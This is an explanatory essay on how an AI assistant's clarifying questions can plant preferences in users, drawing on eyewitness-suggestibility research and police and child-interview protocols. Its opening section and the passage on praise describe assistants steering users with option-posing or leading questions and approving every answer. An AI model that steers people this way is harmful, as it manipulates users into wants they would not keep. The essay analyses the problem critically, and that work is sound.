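# How AI assistants can ask people what they want without planting the answer: lessons from investigative interviewing

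## What does it mean for a question to create a preference?

A clarifying question is one that an AI assistant asks before acting, to fill in what a request left open. Suppose a tired user writes "Help me plan a week off in October" and the assistant replies "Beach or city?" The user picks beach, and the assistant looks up flights and hotels and plans a week on the coast. If the assistant had asked an open question, such as "What would you like from the week?", the user would have talked about staying at home and sleeping late, and mentioned a parent they have not visited since spring. None of that came up, because the user was asked only to choose between a beach and a city.

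The same exchange would have been fine with a different user. If someone who has been looking at pictures of the Algarve for a month, but forgot to say so, answers "beach", the question has drawn out a preference they already had. Someone else has leave to use up and no idea what to do with it. "Beach or city?" gets them thinking about sun and museums for the first time. They find they like the thought of sun, and they would still like it after checking the October weather and considering a week at home. The question has helped them form a preference they didn't have before. Psychologists call this a constructed preference, one that a person forms while answering or choosing instead of retrieving it ready-made. The tired user ends up with a planted preference, which owes its content to the way the assistant put the question and which the person would not keep after informed reflection, though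 this second condition is hard to test.

All three users typed the same word, so an assistant that rereads the conversation can't tell them apart and would book the same hotel for each with the same confidence.

Planting is the least clear of these. It can happen even when someone already has a wish. The tired user had one, but the question bypassed it and put another in its place. "Beach" also may not be a preference when the user types it. It may just be the nicer of the two options on the screen. Half an hour later, after comparing hotels and telling a friend about the trip, the user may really want to go. It is hard to say when an answer becomes a want, and there may be no exact moment.

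Martino Banchio, an economist at Bocconi University, describes a similar case in an opinion piece. A user asks for a restaurant, the assistant asks whether they prefer meat or fish, elegant or informal, and the user ends up feeling that the assistant made the choice. Banchio thinks the most important choice is which questions to ask and in what order, and the assistant makes it before the user answers anything. His main worry is about platforms that earn money from advertising or from keeping people talking. But the October case can happen even when the assistant has no stake in beaches, and the user may not feel steered at all.

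### Kinds of question

A clarifying question is named for its purpose, so it can take almost any form. The usual names for these forms come from research on interviews with child witnesses, where researchers sort everything an interviewer says by how much of the answer it supplies.

| Form | What it is | In the October exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Open invitation | A prompt that names no answer | "Tell me about the week you have in mind." |
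| Directive question | A who, what, when, where or how question about something the person has already mentioned | "Which week in October?" |
| Option-posing question | A yes/no or multiple-choice question whose possible answers come from the questioner | "Would you like to go away or stay at home?" |
| Leading question (also called suggestive) | A question that presupposes a detail or signals which answer the questioner expects | "You'll be wanting some sun, I expect?" |

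Some forms of question bring out more than others. In *The Narrative Coherence of Autistic Children's Accounts of an Experienced Event*, interviewers asked 59 children about a session of games and tasks. Each invitation yielded on average a little over one correct element of the story (who was there, what they did, how it felt), each directive question about 0.6, and each option-posing question about 0.3. The gap somewhat overstates the advantage of invitations, because the interviewers kept option-posing questions for clearing up ambiguities, when there was less left to tell. A child recalling a puzzle is also doing something quite different from an adult planning a holiday. Still, the result fits the ordinary experience that people say more when they aren't given answers to choose from.

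"Beach or city?" is an option-posing question. It is also a leading question, because it assumes that a week off means a trip. Researchers draw the line between the two types differently. In *Developmental Differences in Children's Learning and Use of Forensic Ground Rules*, interviewers could pose options to clear up a contradiction ("did you or your partner wear the bandage first?"), preferably followed immediately by an open prompt, but introducing information the child had not provided counted as an error. By that standard the assistant made an error, since the user had mentioned neither beaches nor cities. *“And Then He Hit Me.” Disclosure Patterns in Forensic Interviews*, a study of preschool children, treats every option-posing question as leading. It reports that leading questions came just before 42% of first disclosures of abuse; counting only suggestive prompts, the figure would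 be 28%.

Official definitions are broad too. A court rule for business disputes in England and Wales, published by the Ministry of Justice, counts a question as leading if it suggests, openly or not, the answer the questioner wants, or if it gives the witness words or facts. The College of Policing's *Non-leading approach to questioning* (2020), a guideline from the professional body for police in England and Wales, lists "Was the person wearing a baseball cap?" as leading, although it is a plain yes/no question. The non-leading version is "What was the person wearing?"

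A question can also lead without offering any options. "Where would you like to go?" is worded as a directive question, but it assumes that the user wants to go somewhere, which the user never said. The same guideline gives "OK, and how did he hit him?" as a non-leading question, which is right only if the witness has already said that he hit him. Whether a question leads therefore depends on what the person has already said as well as on the wording.

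Whether a leading question has any effect depends partly on who hears it. Suggestibility is a person's tendency to accept what a question or questioner implies. Asked "Beach or city?" about a week off, a suggestible user assumes they should take a trip, while a less suggestible one answers "neither". Gudjonsson, Giostra and Vagni (2026), in *Differences in Immediate and Delayed Suggestibility Among Children With Dyslexia and Controls*, use a scale that separates several forms of suggestibility. A person can yield to the leading question itself, for example by picking the beach. They can also shift, which means changing an answer under pressure, as when the assistant responds "Are you sure? The sea is cold in October" and the user switches to the city. In delayed suggestibility, the suggestion appears later in the person's own free account, as it would if the user told a friend a week later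 that they had been longing for the sea. This delayed form matters most for planted preferences, because by then the user has no reason to suspect the question.

### Why assistants ask at all

Assistants could avoid all this by never asking, but then they would have to guess, because most requests leave out information the assistant needs to do the job well. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that searches the literature and writes a long report. They collected 203 cases in which a researcher reworded a query after seeing an answer. In 176 of them, the final version contained information the first lacked. Of those 176 first versions, 45% left out the scope (a period, place or population), 37% a precise technical term, and 33% a preference about the answer,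 such as its format or the criteria for a comparison.

Wen and colleagues then removed such details from benchmark queries and gave the trimmed versions to three agents. The agents mostly did not notice that anything was missing. When they did, they usually stated an assumption and carried on without asking. The reports met the original need clearly less well when scope or terminology was left out. Leaving out preferences had a smaller effect, often not statistically significant. This offers little reassurance about the October user, partly because only 150 of the trimmed queries tested preferences, compared with 477 for scope, and partly because taste matters less in a literature review than on a holiday.

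Wen and colleagues call the added details "omitted information," as if the researchers had known them from the start and not typed them. But Wen and colleagues also point out that users may not yet clearly understand what they need. The researchers added these details after reading an answer, so they probably thought of some of them while reading it.

The harm a wrong guess does depends on how the assistant acts on it. A user can reject an unwanted itinerary in a minute but can't get a refund on a non-refundable booking. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave (2025), gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". It advises assistants to work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask where appropriate. *Asking What Matters* (2026) says that ambiguous instructions to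 coding agents lead to wasted computation and failed tasks. In the same study, however, performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions increased.

So assistants have begun to ask, often in the form of the October question. Anthropic's documentation for developers describes a tool that lets its model Claude ask a user one to four questions, each with two to four options. Claude writes both the questions and the options. The documentation acknowledges that these options will not always cover what people want, and suggests that developers add an "Other" choice with a text box. If the developer had added one, the October user could have typed "stay home and see my mother", provided they still had that thought after reading the word "beach".

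Research on training assistants to ask questions tends to assume that the user already has the answer. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) train an assistant to ask questions before it generates an image. They remove some details from a complete description of the image and rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant then questions a simulated user, a language model that can see the full description, and earns a reward for each missing detail it recovers. A question's value is how much hearing the answer improves the best result the assistant can expect.

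That is reasonable as long as there is a preference to recover. But every simulated user in this set-up is like the one with the Algarve pictures, with a complete preference that the assistant can't see. M R and colleagues also instruct the simulated user to avoid answers that its description does not clearly support, so it can't be led to the extent that it obeys. If the description says "home" and the assistant asks "Beach or city?", the simulated user should choose neither. The human participants in their later test also had a reference image to match. An assistant could therefore do very well in this training and still plant preferences in people who arrive without complete ones, because the reward would not reflect whether it had done so.

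*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the October situation. In the study, 180 participants worked through everyday decisions with an assistant. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions with two options each, such as whether to fit a new smart lock themselves or have someone do it. Neither option was the correct one, and each came with a benefit and a downside, so the questions were more careful than "Beach or city?" Zheng and colleagues describe the answers as elicited preferences. But the scenarios were invented, and probably few participants already had a settled view on who should install the lock. For many of them, the question probably created the preference.

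### The witness and the user

Police officers face a similar problem with witnesses. Investigative interviewing is the practice of questioning people to get a full and accurate account rather than a confession. An interview with a willing witness (less so one with a suspect) is a good deal like the October chat. The witness is trying to help and has some reason to trust the officer. The College of Policing's *Investigative interviewing* (2013) notes that people are more likely to give accurate information when they trust the interviewer's professionalism. Officers then use the account to open new lines of enquiry and question other people, much as "beach" settles the flights, the hotel and the assistant's next question. But trust also makes a hint persuasive. In the model of suggestibility used by Gudjonsson and colleagues, a person takes up a suggestion only when they are uncertain, trust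 the questioner and expect to be able to answer. A tired user who has not thought about October, likes the assistant and sees two easy options meets all three conditions. The rules that police forces wrote for asking without leading are therefore worth examining.

The main difference is that an investigator can check a witness's account against an event, while there may be nothing to check a preference against. The College of Policing tells interviewers always to test an account against what they already know or can reasonably establish. Researchers can go further and stage the event themselves. In the study of children's accounts, they knew which games the children had played and counted only correct details. Nobody can do this for the October user, because there is no record of what they wanted before the assistant replied.

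A memory differs from a preference because it is of something that happened, and what happened stays the same even if the memory changes. The memory itself can be as easy to alter as a preference. The Ministry of Justice's rule describes human memory as "fluid and malleable", and warns that outside influences can alter it without the person being aware of the change. Some preferences do leave evidence. The user may have written to their parent in September about a visit, or spent the last three Octobers at home. An assistant could also ask again next week in different words. Such evidence helps, but old messages show what someone wanted at the time, and the repeated question can also be leading.

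The difference also changes what counts as a mistake. If a witness mentions a baseball cap only because an officer brought it up, the cap does not belong in the statement, even if there happened to be one. But a preference that began with the assistant's question may still be a good one. The user with leave to use up formed theirs that way and enjoyed the week. An interviewer can therefore simply aim to keep their own suggestions out of the account. An assistant with the same aim would protect the tired user but serve the undecided one less well.

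## How do questions change what witnesses remember and report?

Interviewers who want to avoid suggesting answers have to watch for very small cues, perhaps even the choice of a verb. In the best-known experiment on this, *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), Loftus and Palmer showed 45 students seven short films of car accidents and, after each one, had them estimate the cars' speed. Nine students read a question about how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other. Four other groups of nine read the same question with "smashed into", "collided with", "bumped into" or "contacted". The average estimate was 40.8 mph for "smashed", 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted". Actual speed made less difference. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds, and the students' average estimate was 37.7 mph for the 20 mph crash and 36.1 for one of the 40 mph crashes.

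None of this shows that anyone's memory changed. A student who can't decide between 30 and 40 may choose the speed that best fits the verb. To test whether memory was affected, Loftus and Palmer ran a second experiment, in which 150 students watched a film containing a four-second crash. Fifty answered the "smashed" question, fifty the "hit" question, and fifty no question about speed. A week later they all answered "Did you see any broken glass?", though the film showed none. Sixteen of the "smashed" group said yes, against seven of the "hit" group and six of the group not asked about speed. Two thirds of the "smashed" group still answered correctly, but since nobody had mentioned glass the week before, the verb seems to have made some students remember a worse accident.

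The speed result has not held up well. Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024), in *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, tested 1,204 people online, comparing "smashed" with "hit" and then with "contacted", and found no overall difference in either case. They list several earlier failures to find the effect, going back to 1978. People assigned to first describe the accident in their own words were no more resistant to the verb overall than people assigned to list capital cities. Those who wrote longer accounts were less swayed, perhaps because they remembered the accident better and so had more to write.

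Holmes and colleagues did not repeat the question about glass. In *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope*, Zwaan describes preparations for a large replication in about 20 languages. He also reports an unexpected detail from an interview with Elizabeth Loftus, who recalls that the students may have heard glass breaking on the film. If so, students who reported broken glass were partly drawing a sensible inference from the sound. But all the groups watched the same film, so the sound alone can't explain why the "smashed" group reported more glass.

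### What a question takes for granted

There is better evidence for the effect of questions that treat something as already established. Loftus (1975), in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, showed 150 students a video of a car accident. Half of them then had to say how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn" on a country road, though the video contained no barn. The other half got the same question without the barn. A week later, 17.3% of the students who had read about the barn said they had seen one, compared with 2.7% of the others.

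Perhaps any mention of a barn would have been enough, even in a question that didn't assume there was one. Loftus tested this with another film and five objects that weren't in it. One group answered direct questions, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" A second group answered questions that assumed the object was there, such as whether they had seen the children getting on the bus. A third group answered no questions about the objects. A week later, Loftus asked all the students whether they had seen the objects. On average, 8.4% of those with no earlier question said yes, compared with 15.6% after direct questions and 29.2% after questions that assumed the object. The rise after direct questions was not statistically significant, so asking directly about a missing object may do some harm, but assuming it was there does more.

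A person can also move towards a suggestion without adopting it. After showing students a video of eight demonstrators disrupting a class, Loftus asked some about the leader of "the four demonstrators" and others about the leader of "the twelve". A week later, she asked how many demonstrators there had been. The first group's answers averaged 6.4 and the second group's averaged 8.9. Only a tenth of each group gave the number from the question, and the averages still differed when Loftus left those students out. An investigator who looked only for witnesses repeating the suggested number would miss most of the effect.

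People miss these assumptions because the question is about something else. To estimate the car's speed as it passed the barn, a student has to picture the car on that stretch of road, and so pictures the barn too. In Loftus's account, the assumed detail works like a pointer to a place in memory. If something is already stored there, the question may strengthen it; otherwise, the person may store the detail as new information. According to Dodd, a listener who can't check the assumption will probably treat it as fact. That is usually reasonable, since people who say "the barn" have generally seen one.

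Wording can also affect what people say about their own lives, even when a question contains nothing false. In an unpublished study that Loftus describes in the same paper, 40 people answered questions about headaches for what they took to be market research. Those asked how many other headache products they had tried, "1? 2? 3?", reported an average of 3.3, while those offered "1? 5? 10?" reported 5.2. People asked whether they got headaches "frequently", and if so how often, reported an average of 2.2 a week, while those asked whether they got them "occasionally" reported 0.7. The true figures were unknown, so we can't tell which answers were more accurate. People evidently infer from a list of options what range the questioner considers normal, and they would do the same if an assistant offered options for a holiday budget.

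### Confusing where a detail came from

A witness may remember a detail from a question but forget where it came from. For example, they can remember a yield sign but forget that it was only mentioned in a question. Psychologists call this source confusion, or a source-monitoring error. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Loftus and Palmer proposed that people merge what they saw with what they learned later until they can't separate the two.

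In *The history of an idea*, Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025) review fifty years of work on what strengthens the effect of misleading information. The longer after an event people receive the information, the more likely they are to accept it, probably because they remember less of the event to compare it with. Repeating a false detail adds to the effect, and repeating it in different forms adds more. In older studies, warning people after they received the misleading information was much less effective than warning them before. A later analysis found that warnings given afterwards removed nearly half the effect on average, though in some experiments they did nothing.

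People report an event less accurately after encountering misleading information about it, a general finding called the misinformation effect. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, a meta-analysis of 480 studies with about 59,000 participants, puts the average effect at 0.735 standard deviations. This means that a typical misled participant was less accurate than roughly three quarters of those who had not been misled. This is much stronger evidence than the experiment with the verbs. The average covers more than leading questions, because many experimenters supply the false details in other ways, such as through another witness's statement. The results also varied so much that the meta-analysis suggests thinking of the misinformation effect as a group of related effects.

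### Pressure, praise and a single theory

The witnesses described so far may have come to believe the false details they reported. People also say what an interviewer wants to hear without believing it, which psychologists call compliance. Young children interviewed by adults are the obvious concern, and that concern grew out of criminal cases. In the McMartin preschool case in California in the 1980s, prosecutors accused teachers of abusing large numbers of children, based on interviews that researchers later criticized line by line.

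Garven and colleagues (1998) tried the techniques from those interviews on 66 children aged three to six. A visitor came to their preschool, read them a story and handed out treats. A week later an interviewer asked about things the visitor had done and things he had not. The interviewer asked some children only leading questions. With the rest, the interviewer also said that other children had already told, praised yes answers, showed disappointment at no answers, and asked again. Children who got only the leading questions wrongly agreed with 17% of the accusations, while those who were also pressured wrongly agreed with 58% after interviews lasting only a few minutes.

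The experiment combined several techniques, so it couldn't show which mattered. A follow-up, *Allegations of wrongdoing* (2000), tested praise and disapproval separately from talk about other witnesses in interviews with 120 children aged five to seven. Children who received praise and disapproval made 35% of the possible false allegations against the visitor, and the comparison group made 12%. These experiments don't exaggerate what happened in the cases. In a comparison of 54 interviews, *Suggestive interviewing in the McMartin Preschool and Kelly Michaels daycare abuse cases* (2006) reports that suggestive techniques were much more common in those two cases than in interviews by an ordinary child protection service.

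The usual measure of how adults respond to leading questions and pressure is the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale. The tester reads out a short story, has the person recall it, and then asks 20 questions, 15 of them misleading. The tester then says firmly that the person has made mistakes, even if they haven't, and asks all the questions again. The yield score counts the misleading questions the person went along with in the first round, and the shift score counts the answers they changed in the second. A person can score high on one and low on the other. People with lower intelligence or poorer memory tend to score higher. The scale records only what people say, so a high shift score may mean that someone has lost confidence in their memory or that they want the tester to stop.

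Experts have used the scale in court to argue that a witness or suspect was easily led. Loftus and colleagues doubt that this works, because people who accept misinformation in one kind of task are not much more likely to form false memories in others. Young children, older adults and people who score lower on intelligence tests generally accept more misinformation, but people with exceptionally detailed memories of their own lives were misled as often as anyone else. An interviewer therefore can't safely judge who could be asked a leading question without harm.

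Praise can also turn a guess into a memory. Zaragoza and colleagues (2001) showed adults a film clip and asked about things that never happened in it, such as where a character was bleeding after a fall that had drawn no blood. Participants had to answer, guessing if necessary. The interviewer praised or agreed with some of these invented answers, for instance by saying that "knee" was correct, and responded neutrally to others. A week later, participants were more likely to remember the invented events that the interviewer had confirmed, and more confident about them. They were also more likely to bring up these events unprompted a month or two later.

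The false details came from the participants, and the interviewer never suggested a knee. So an interviewer can ask a question that offers no answers, get a guess from someone who doesn't know, and fix the guess in place with a friendly "that's right". Later experiments have repeated the finding, even with people who were specifically warned about the misleading interview before they gave their account. Researchers have since found similar results with an AI interviewer. This may be the most worrying result in the literature for an assistant that habitually approves of every answer, though nobody in these experiments was stating a preference.

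Interviewers who are sure what happened tend to ask only about that. Leichtman and Ceci (1995) show that repeated questions of this kind, combined with earlier stories about a person, can lead young children to report events that never happened. A stranger called Sam Stone spent two minutes in a preschool and damaged nothing. Before the visit, the researchers had told some of the children stories about how clumsy he was. Over the ten weeks after it, interviewers asked some of the children questions that assumed Sam had ripped a book and soiled a teddy bear. Then a new interviewer asked what had happened. Of the three- and four-year-olds who had both heard the stories and answered the leading questions, 72% said Sam had done at least one of the two things. When asked whether they had seen it themselves, 44% said yes, and 21% still said so when the interviewer gently questioned it. Very few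 of the children who had heard no stories and been asked no leading questions accused him of anything.

The drop from 72% to 21% roughly shows how much was compliance, although some children may have backed down because a second adult seemed to want a different answer. The interviewers followed a script, so the experiment can't show how an interviewer settles on a theory. An interviewer who already suspected Sam would ask about the book and the bear, hear a few yeses, and have no reason to ask who else had been in the room.

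### Does the memory change, or only the answer?

Loftus originally believed that misleading questions alter a witness's memory. Her best evidence came from a 1978 experiment with David Miller and Helen Burns. Participants saw slides of a car at a road sign, and some then read a question that mentioned the wrong sign. When asked which of the two signs they had seen, the misled participants picked the original less often than the others did, as one would expect if the suggestion had replaced their memory of it.

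McCloskey and Zaragoza (1985) pointed out that the same scores could come about without anyone's memory changing. Suppose 100 people see a thief holding a hammer, and 40 of them remember it. The other 60 guess between a hammer and a screwdriver, and 30 guess right, so 70 people answer correctly, which is about how people did in such tests when nobody misled them. Now suppose another 100 people see the same thief, 40 remember the hammer, and all of them later read about a screwdriver. The 40 still choose the hammer. Of the other 60, perhaps 30 choose the screwdriver because they recall reading about it. The last 30 guess, and 15 guess right. The total falls from 70 to 55, even though nobody has lost a memory of the hammer.

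McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore changed the test, asking people to choose between the hammer and a wrench that nobody had mentioned. Since the screwdriver was no longer an option, people who had read about it but didn't remember the hammer had to guess, as did anyone else who didn't remember. If the suggestion had erased some people's memories of the hammer, the misled group should still have done worse, but in a series of experiments they did not.

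Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985), in *The Fate of Memory*, accepted that this explanation was plausible but argued that the new test might not be sensitive enough to settle the question. In the made-up example above, if the suggestion erased the memory of the hammer for five of the 40 people who remembered it, those five would guess, and about half would still be right. The total number of correct answers would drop from 70 to 67.5, which an experiment of ordinary size could easily miss. Loftus and Hoffman (1989) later thought that memory impairment played some part, but that a bigger part was people accepting the suggestion and so coming to hold a memory they did not have before. A witness who never noticed the tool could then sincerely but wrongly report a screwdriver without having lost any memory.

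The most recent test does not rule out either side. In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the 1978 study online, using a car accident made in the video game *Grand Theft Auto* and statements from supposed fellow witnesses. Misled participants again reported the correct traffic sign less often. To test whether people were only giving the answer that seemed to be wanted, the researchers repeated the experiment with four signs to choose from and points to bet on the answer. The effect shrank but did not disappear. In another version, participants got the misleading information before the video, and the effect vanished. This counts against the idea that people report whichever detail comes to mind most readily, and fits better with later information blocking or overwriting the original. However, Wiechert and colleagues warn that the changed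 order may itself explain the result.

It makes a practical difference who is right. If a leading question changes only the answer, a better question tomorrow may still bring out what the witness saw. If it overwrites the memory, no later question can. Since some of the effect seems to be of each kind and an interviewer can't tell which has happened, the careful course is to get the account before suggesting anything. (In experiments on what is called choice blindness, people even defend choices they never made, which raises the same puzzle about preferences.)

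### Can an interviewer plant a whole memory?

In the 1995 "lost in the mall" study, Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell tried to plant a memory of an entire childhood event rather than a small detail. They collected true stories from a relative of each participant and added a false one, in which the participant got lost in a shopping mall at about age six and was rescued by an elderly person. Over a few interviews, about a quarter of the participants came to remember some or all of the false event.

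Many such studies followed, with varying methods and scoring. Scoboria and colleagues (2017) applied a single scoring scheme to transcripts from eight of them and classified 30.4% of cases as false memories. The choice of scoring scheme can greatly change the result. Shaw and Porter reported in 2015 that 70% of their participants had formed false memories of committing a crime as teenagers. Other researchers rescored the data, separating participants who remembered the crime from those who only believed it had happened. They classified 26% as having false memories and another 43% as having false beliefs.

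Murphy and colleagues (2023) repeated the mall study in Ireland and reported false memories in 35% of participants. In *Lost in the Mall?*, Andrews and Brewin checked these people's transcripts for six core details that the interviewers had suggested, and found that they recalled fewer than two on average. Being lost was not recalled by 20% of those credited with a full false memory and 58% of those credited with a partial one. Some may have been describing real visits to shops. Murphy's team had also counted many more false memories than the participants themselves reported.

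The reply, *Still Lost in the Mall*, says that on Andrews and Brewin's reading only 4% of the participants formed a false memory. It rejects that reading because people build memories partly from real fragments, so a false memory should contain some too. That seems right, but it doesn't address the participants who never recalled being lost, and it is hard to see how they could be said to remember being lost in a mall. The objection that the remembered events may really have happened is easier to answer, at least in principle. In one experiment, a fake advertisement led 16% of participants to remember shaking hands with Bugs Bunny at Disneyland, which could not have happened because he is a Warner Brothers character.

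The argument is heated partly because lawyers use the mall study to cast doubt on people who report sexual abuse. Royal Holloway's *New research interrogates implanting and judgements of false memory* (2025) notes that Harvey Weinstein's defence team cited it. *Is It Time To Leave The Shopping Mall Behind* (Szojka, 2025) questions how well such studies measure false memories and how far they apply outside the laboratory. Neither 35% nor 4% is much of a guide to the effect of ordinary questions, because participants in the mall studies had several interviews and believed that a relative had vouched for the story, a much stronger influence than a question that mentions a barn.

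### Features that make a question risky

Wood (2000), in *How Sexual Abuse Interviews Go Astray*, sorts the techniques that critics of child interviews object to into four kinds: suggestiveness, influence, reinforcement, and removal from direct experience, such as asking a child to pretend or speculate. The experiments support a somewhat more specific list. The risk rises when an interviewer:

- treats as settled something the person has not mentioned, as with "the barn";
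- supplies the possible answers, or a range of numbers that makes some answers look normal;
- says what other people have answered;
- presses for a guess when the person doesn't know;
- repeats a question after hinting that the answer was wrong;
- greets some answers with praise or agreement and others with silence or disappointment;
- asks only about one version of events;
- asks about something the person remembers poorly, or asks long afterwards.

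Loaded verbs such as "smashed" may belong here as well, but after the failed replications the case for including them is weak.

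## What rules did police forces adopt for asking questions?

Court cases did more than experiments to change how British police ask questions. After Maxwell Confait was killed in London in 1972, detectives took confessions from three youths, one with a learning disability. A jury convicted them, but the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 1975. The case helped bring about a royal commission and then the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which covers England and Wales. The Act required judges to exclude any confession the defence challenged unless the prosecution could show that police had not obtained it by oppression or in circumstances likely to make it unreliable. It also provided for tape-recording interviews with suspects, which police stations introduced over the following years.

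Recording let judges hear how police questioned suspects, though it did not in itself improve the questioning. In 1992 the Court of Appeal listened to tapes from a murder case in Cardiff. Officers had shouted at a suspect, Stephen Miller, who denied the killing more than 300 times before he confessed. The court freed him and two other men. It had recently quashed the convictions of the Guildford Four and the Birmingham Six for pub bombings in 1974, and those convictions had also relied heavily on confessions.

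Police in England and Wales adopted PEACE, a model of investigative interviewing, in the early 1990s. A version of it is now the core of the United Nations' *Manual on Investigative Interviewing for Criminal Investigation* (2024), written for UN police officers and the national forces they train.

Many American police learned the Reid technique instead, which John E. Reid, a polygraph expert and former Chicago officer, developed in the 1950s. Once investigators believe a suspect is guilty, the interrogator tells the suspect that the evidence clearly shows it, discourages denials and suggests reasons that make the crime look more excusable. The interrogator then offers a choice, such as whether the suspect planned the crime or acted on the spur of the moment. Either answer admits the crime, just as either answer to "Beach or city?" accepts the idea of a trip. Supporters say the technique gets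 information from people who would otherwise give none. But the Association for the Prevention of Torture's *Principles on Effective Interviewing for Investigations and Information Gathering* (2021), usually known as the Méndez Principles, list moral excuses and hints of leniency among the methods that increase false confessions.

### PEACE

The letters in PEACE stand for planning and preparation, engage and explain, account, closure, and evaluation. The United Nations illustrates the method with an invented case. Someone has broken into a newspaper shop at night, and the police find the fingerprint of a convicted burglar, Billy Joen, on the inside of a piece of broken window.

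In the planning stage, the interviewer works out how an innocent man's fingerprint could have got there. Joen may be a regular customer, or may have made deliveries to the shop. He may have walked past after the break-in and touched the glass, or once worked for a window maker. The interviewer plans to cover each of these possibilities in the interview. The interviewer also decides which evidence to reveal and when, and arranges practical matters such as a lawyer, an interpreter and a working recorder.

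To engage and explain, the interviewer starts the recording, gives their name and role, asks how the person would like to be addressed, and explains the purpose of the interview and the person's rights. The person then repeats the rights back, which shows whether they have understood them. The interviewer also says that they will ask for a full account, try not to interrupt it, and ask some questions afterwards. They ask the person to leave nothing out, even if it seems irrelevant, and to say if a question is unclear. This should build rapport, but officers may not pretend to be the person's friend.

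The account has two parts. First the person tells the whole story in their own way, while the interviewer listens and notes the people, places, actions, times and objects mentioned. If the person falls silent, the interviewer waits. The interviewer goes back over the story only when it is finished, taking one topic at a time in a sequence the United Nations calls a funnel. Each topic starts with a new invitation, such as "tell me in detail about the car". The interviewer then asks who, what, when, where, why and how, perhaps adds a closed question or two to prevent misunderstandings, and finally gives a summary that the person can correct. The manual compares closed questions to fetching water from a mountain one bucket at a time, and open ones to laying a hose.

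In Joen's case, the interviewer shows him a picture of the shop and asks about every contact he has ever had with it. Joen says he has never been there, which rules out every innocent explanation for the fingerprint. The interviewer then checks whether he means that he has never been "anywhere near this shop", and Joen agrees, though he had said only that he had never been to the place or visited the shop. When the interviewer tells him about the fingerprint, Joen asks for his lawyer. The manual teaches officers elsewhere not to twist what a person has said, yet the interviewer does so slightly in a model interview written to teach that rule.

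At closure, the interviewer asks whether the person has anything to add, reads the account back, answers questions and explains what happens next. In the evaluation, after the person has left, the interviewer considers how the account affects the investigation and what further enquiries are needed. The interviewer then reviews the recording with a frank colleague, because officers are generally poor at judging their own interviews.

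PEACE incorporates a method called conversation management for interviewing suspects, and free recall or the cognitive interview for witnesses and victims.

### The cognitive interview

Two American psychologists, Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman, developed the cognitive interview in the 1980s to help willing witnesses remember more. It has four classic prompts. The interviewer asks the witness to:

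- think themselves back into the scene, including what they could hear and smell and how they felt;
- report everything, however trivial or incomplete;
- tell the events in a different order, for instance backwards from the end;
- describe what someone else at the scene could have seen.

The first prompt helps because people remember more when they have the surroundings and mood of the event in mind. The second helps because witnesses don't know which details matter, and one small detail may bring back another. Changing the order or the viewpoint may bring out details that the first telling missed. None of the prompts contains any information about the event, so they can't add a barn or a baseball cap to a witness's memory. Only the change of viewpoint is doubtful, because a witness who tries to imagine what the cashier saw may start to guess.

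The interviewer also lets the witness lead the conversation. Most people expect an official to ask a string of questions, so they give short answers and wait for the next one. In a cognitive interview, the interviewer explains that the witness is the one who was there and should do most of the talking. Later questions follow the order of the witness's account instead of a form. Interruptions break the witness's concentration, which is hard to get back, and after a few the witness stops offering long answers.

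*What is the Cognitive Interview?*, from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes the method as a toolbox from which interviewers should choose the parts that suit the person and the situation. The person has to be cooperative. The October user is, so this method is the closest of the four to a chat with an assistant, but the user has no scene to recall because the week hasn't happened yet.

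### The protocol for children

Children are more likely than adults to think that a grown-up already knows the answer. The most researched protocol for interviewing them is named after the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD). CrimeSolutions' *NICHD Investigative Interview Protocol*, a summary from the US Department of Justice, lists police officers, social workers, doctors and prosecutors among the people who can use it.

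The NICHD Protocol has two versions. According to *Assessing the Individual Interviewer Rapport-Building and Supportive Techniques of the R-NICHD Protocol*, researchers designed the original for children who were generally willing to talk and the revised version to help reluctant ones too. *Forensic Interview Techniques in Child Sexual Abuse Cases* explains that both versions have the same phases, but in the revised one the interviewer gets to know the child before going through the ground rules. ISPCAN's *Revised Investigative Interview* (2021), a script from an international society for preventing child abuse, follows the revised order and gives the interviewer's lines almost word for word.

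After talking about what they like doing, the child practises the ground rules. The interviewer asks something the child can't know, such as what the interviewer had for breakfast. If the child guesses, the interviewer points out that the child wasn't there and asks them not to guess. Next the interviewer says something plainly wrong, such as telling a five-year-old boy that he is a two-year-old girl, and waits for the child to object. If the child only says no, the interviewer asks what would be right. The interviewer also tells the child that it is important to answer when they do know, presumably so that they don't use "I don't know" to avoid every question.

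Then the child practises describing an event. Before the interview, the interviewer has found out about a recent, short and happy event, such as a birthday party, unrelated to the suspected abuse. The child describes it from beginning to end, and the interviewer asks "And then what happened?" as often as necessary. The interviewer then asks what happened between two moments the child mentioned, or asks for more about an object or a feeling. The child learns how much detail the interviewer wants and gets used to the prompts that the interviewer will use later to ask about the suspected abuse.

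The interviewer approaches the allegation in steps. The interviewer first says that something may have happened to the child and asks the child to tell everything about it. If the child doesn't report anything, the interviewer reveals a little more with each prompt, such as that the child talked to a teacher, that someone saw a bruise, or a place and a time. Near the end, the interviewer asks "has anybody been bothering you?" and briefly summarizes the allegation without naming the suspect.

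Once the child has begun to describe what happened, the interviewer uses all the invitations before asking directive questions, which cover only important details that are still missing or unclear. During a break, the interviewer then writes down any option-posing questions that still seem necessary and tries to replace them with more open ones. The interviewer asks any that remain last, and each refers to something the child has said. In the script's example, a girl called Sarah has talked about being in the kitchen with Lewis, and the interviewer asks whether other people were there. When she confirms something, the interviewer says, "Tell me everything about that."

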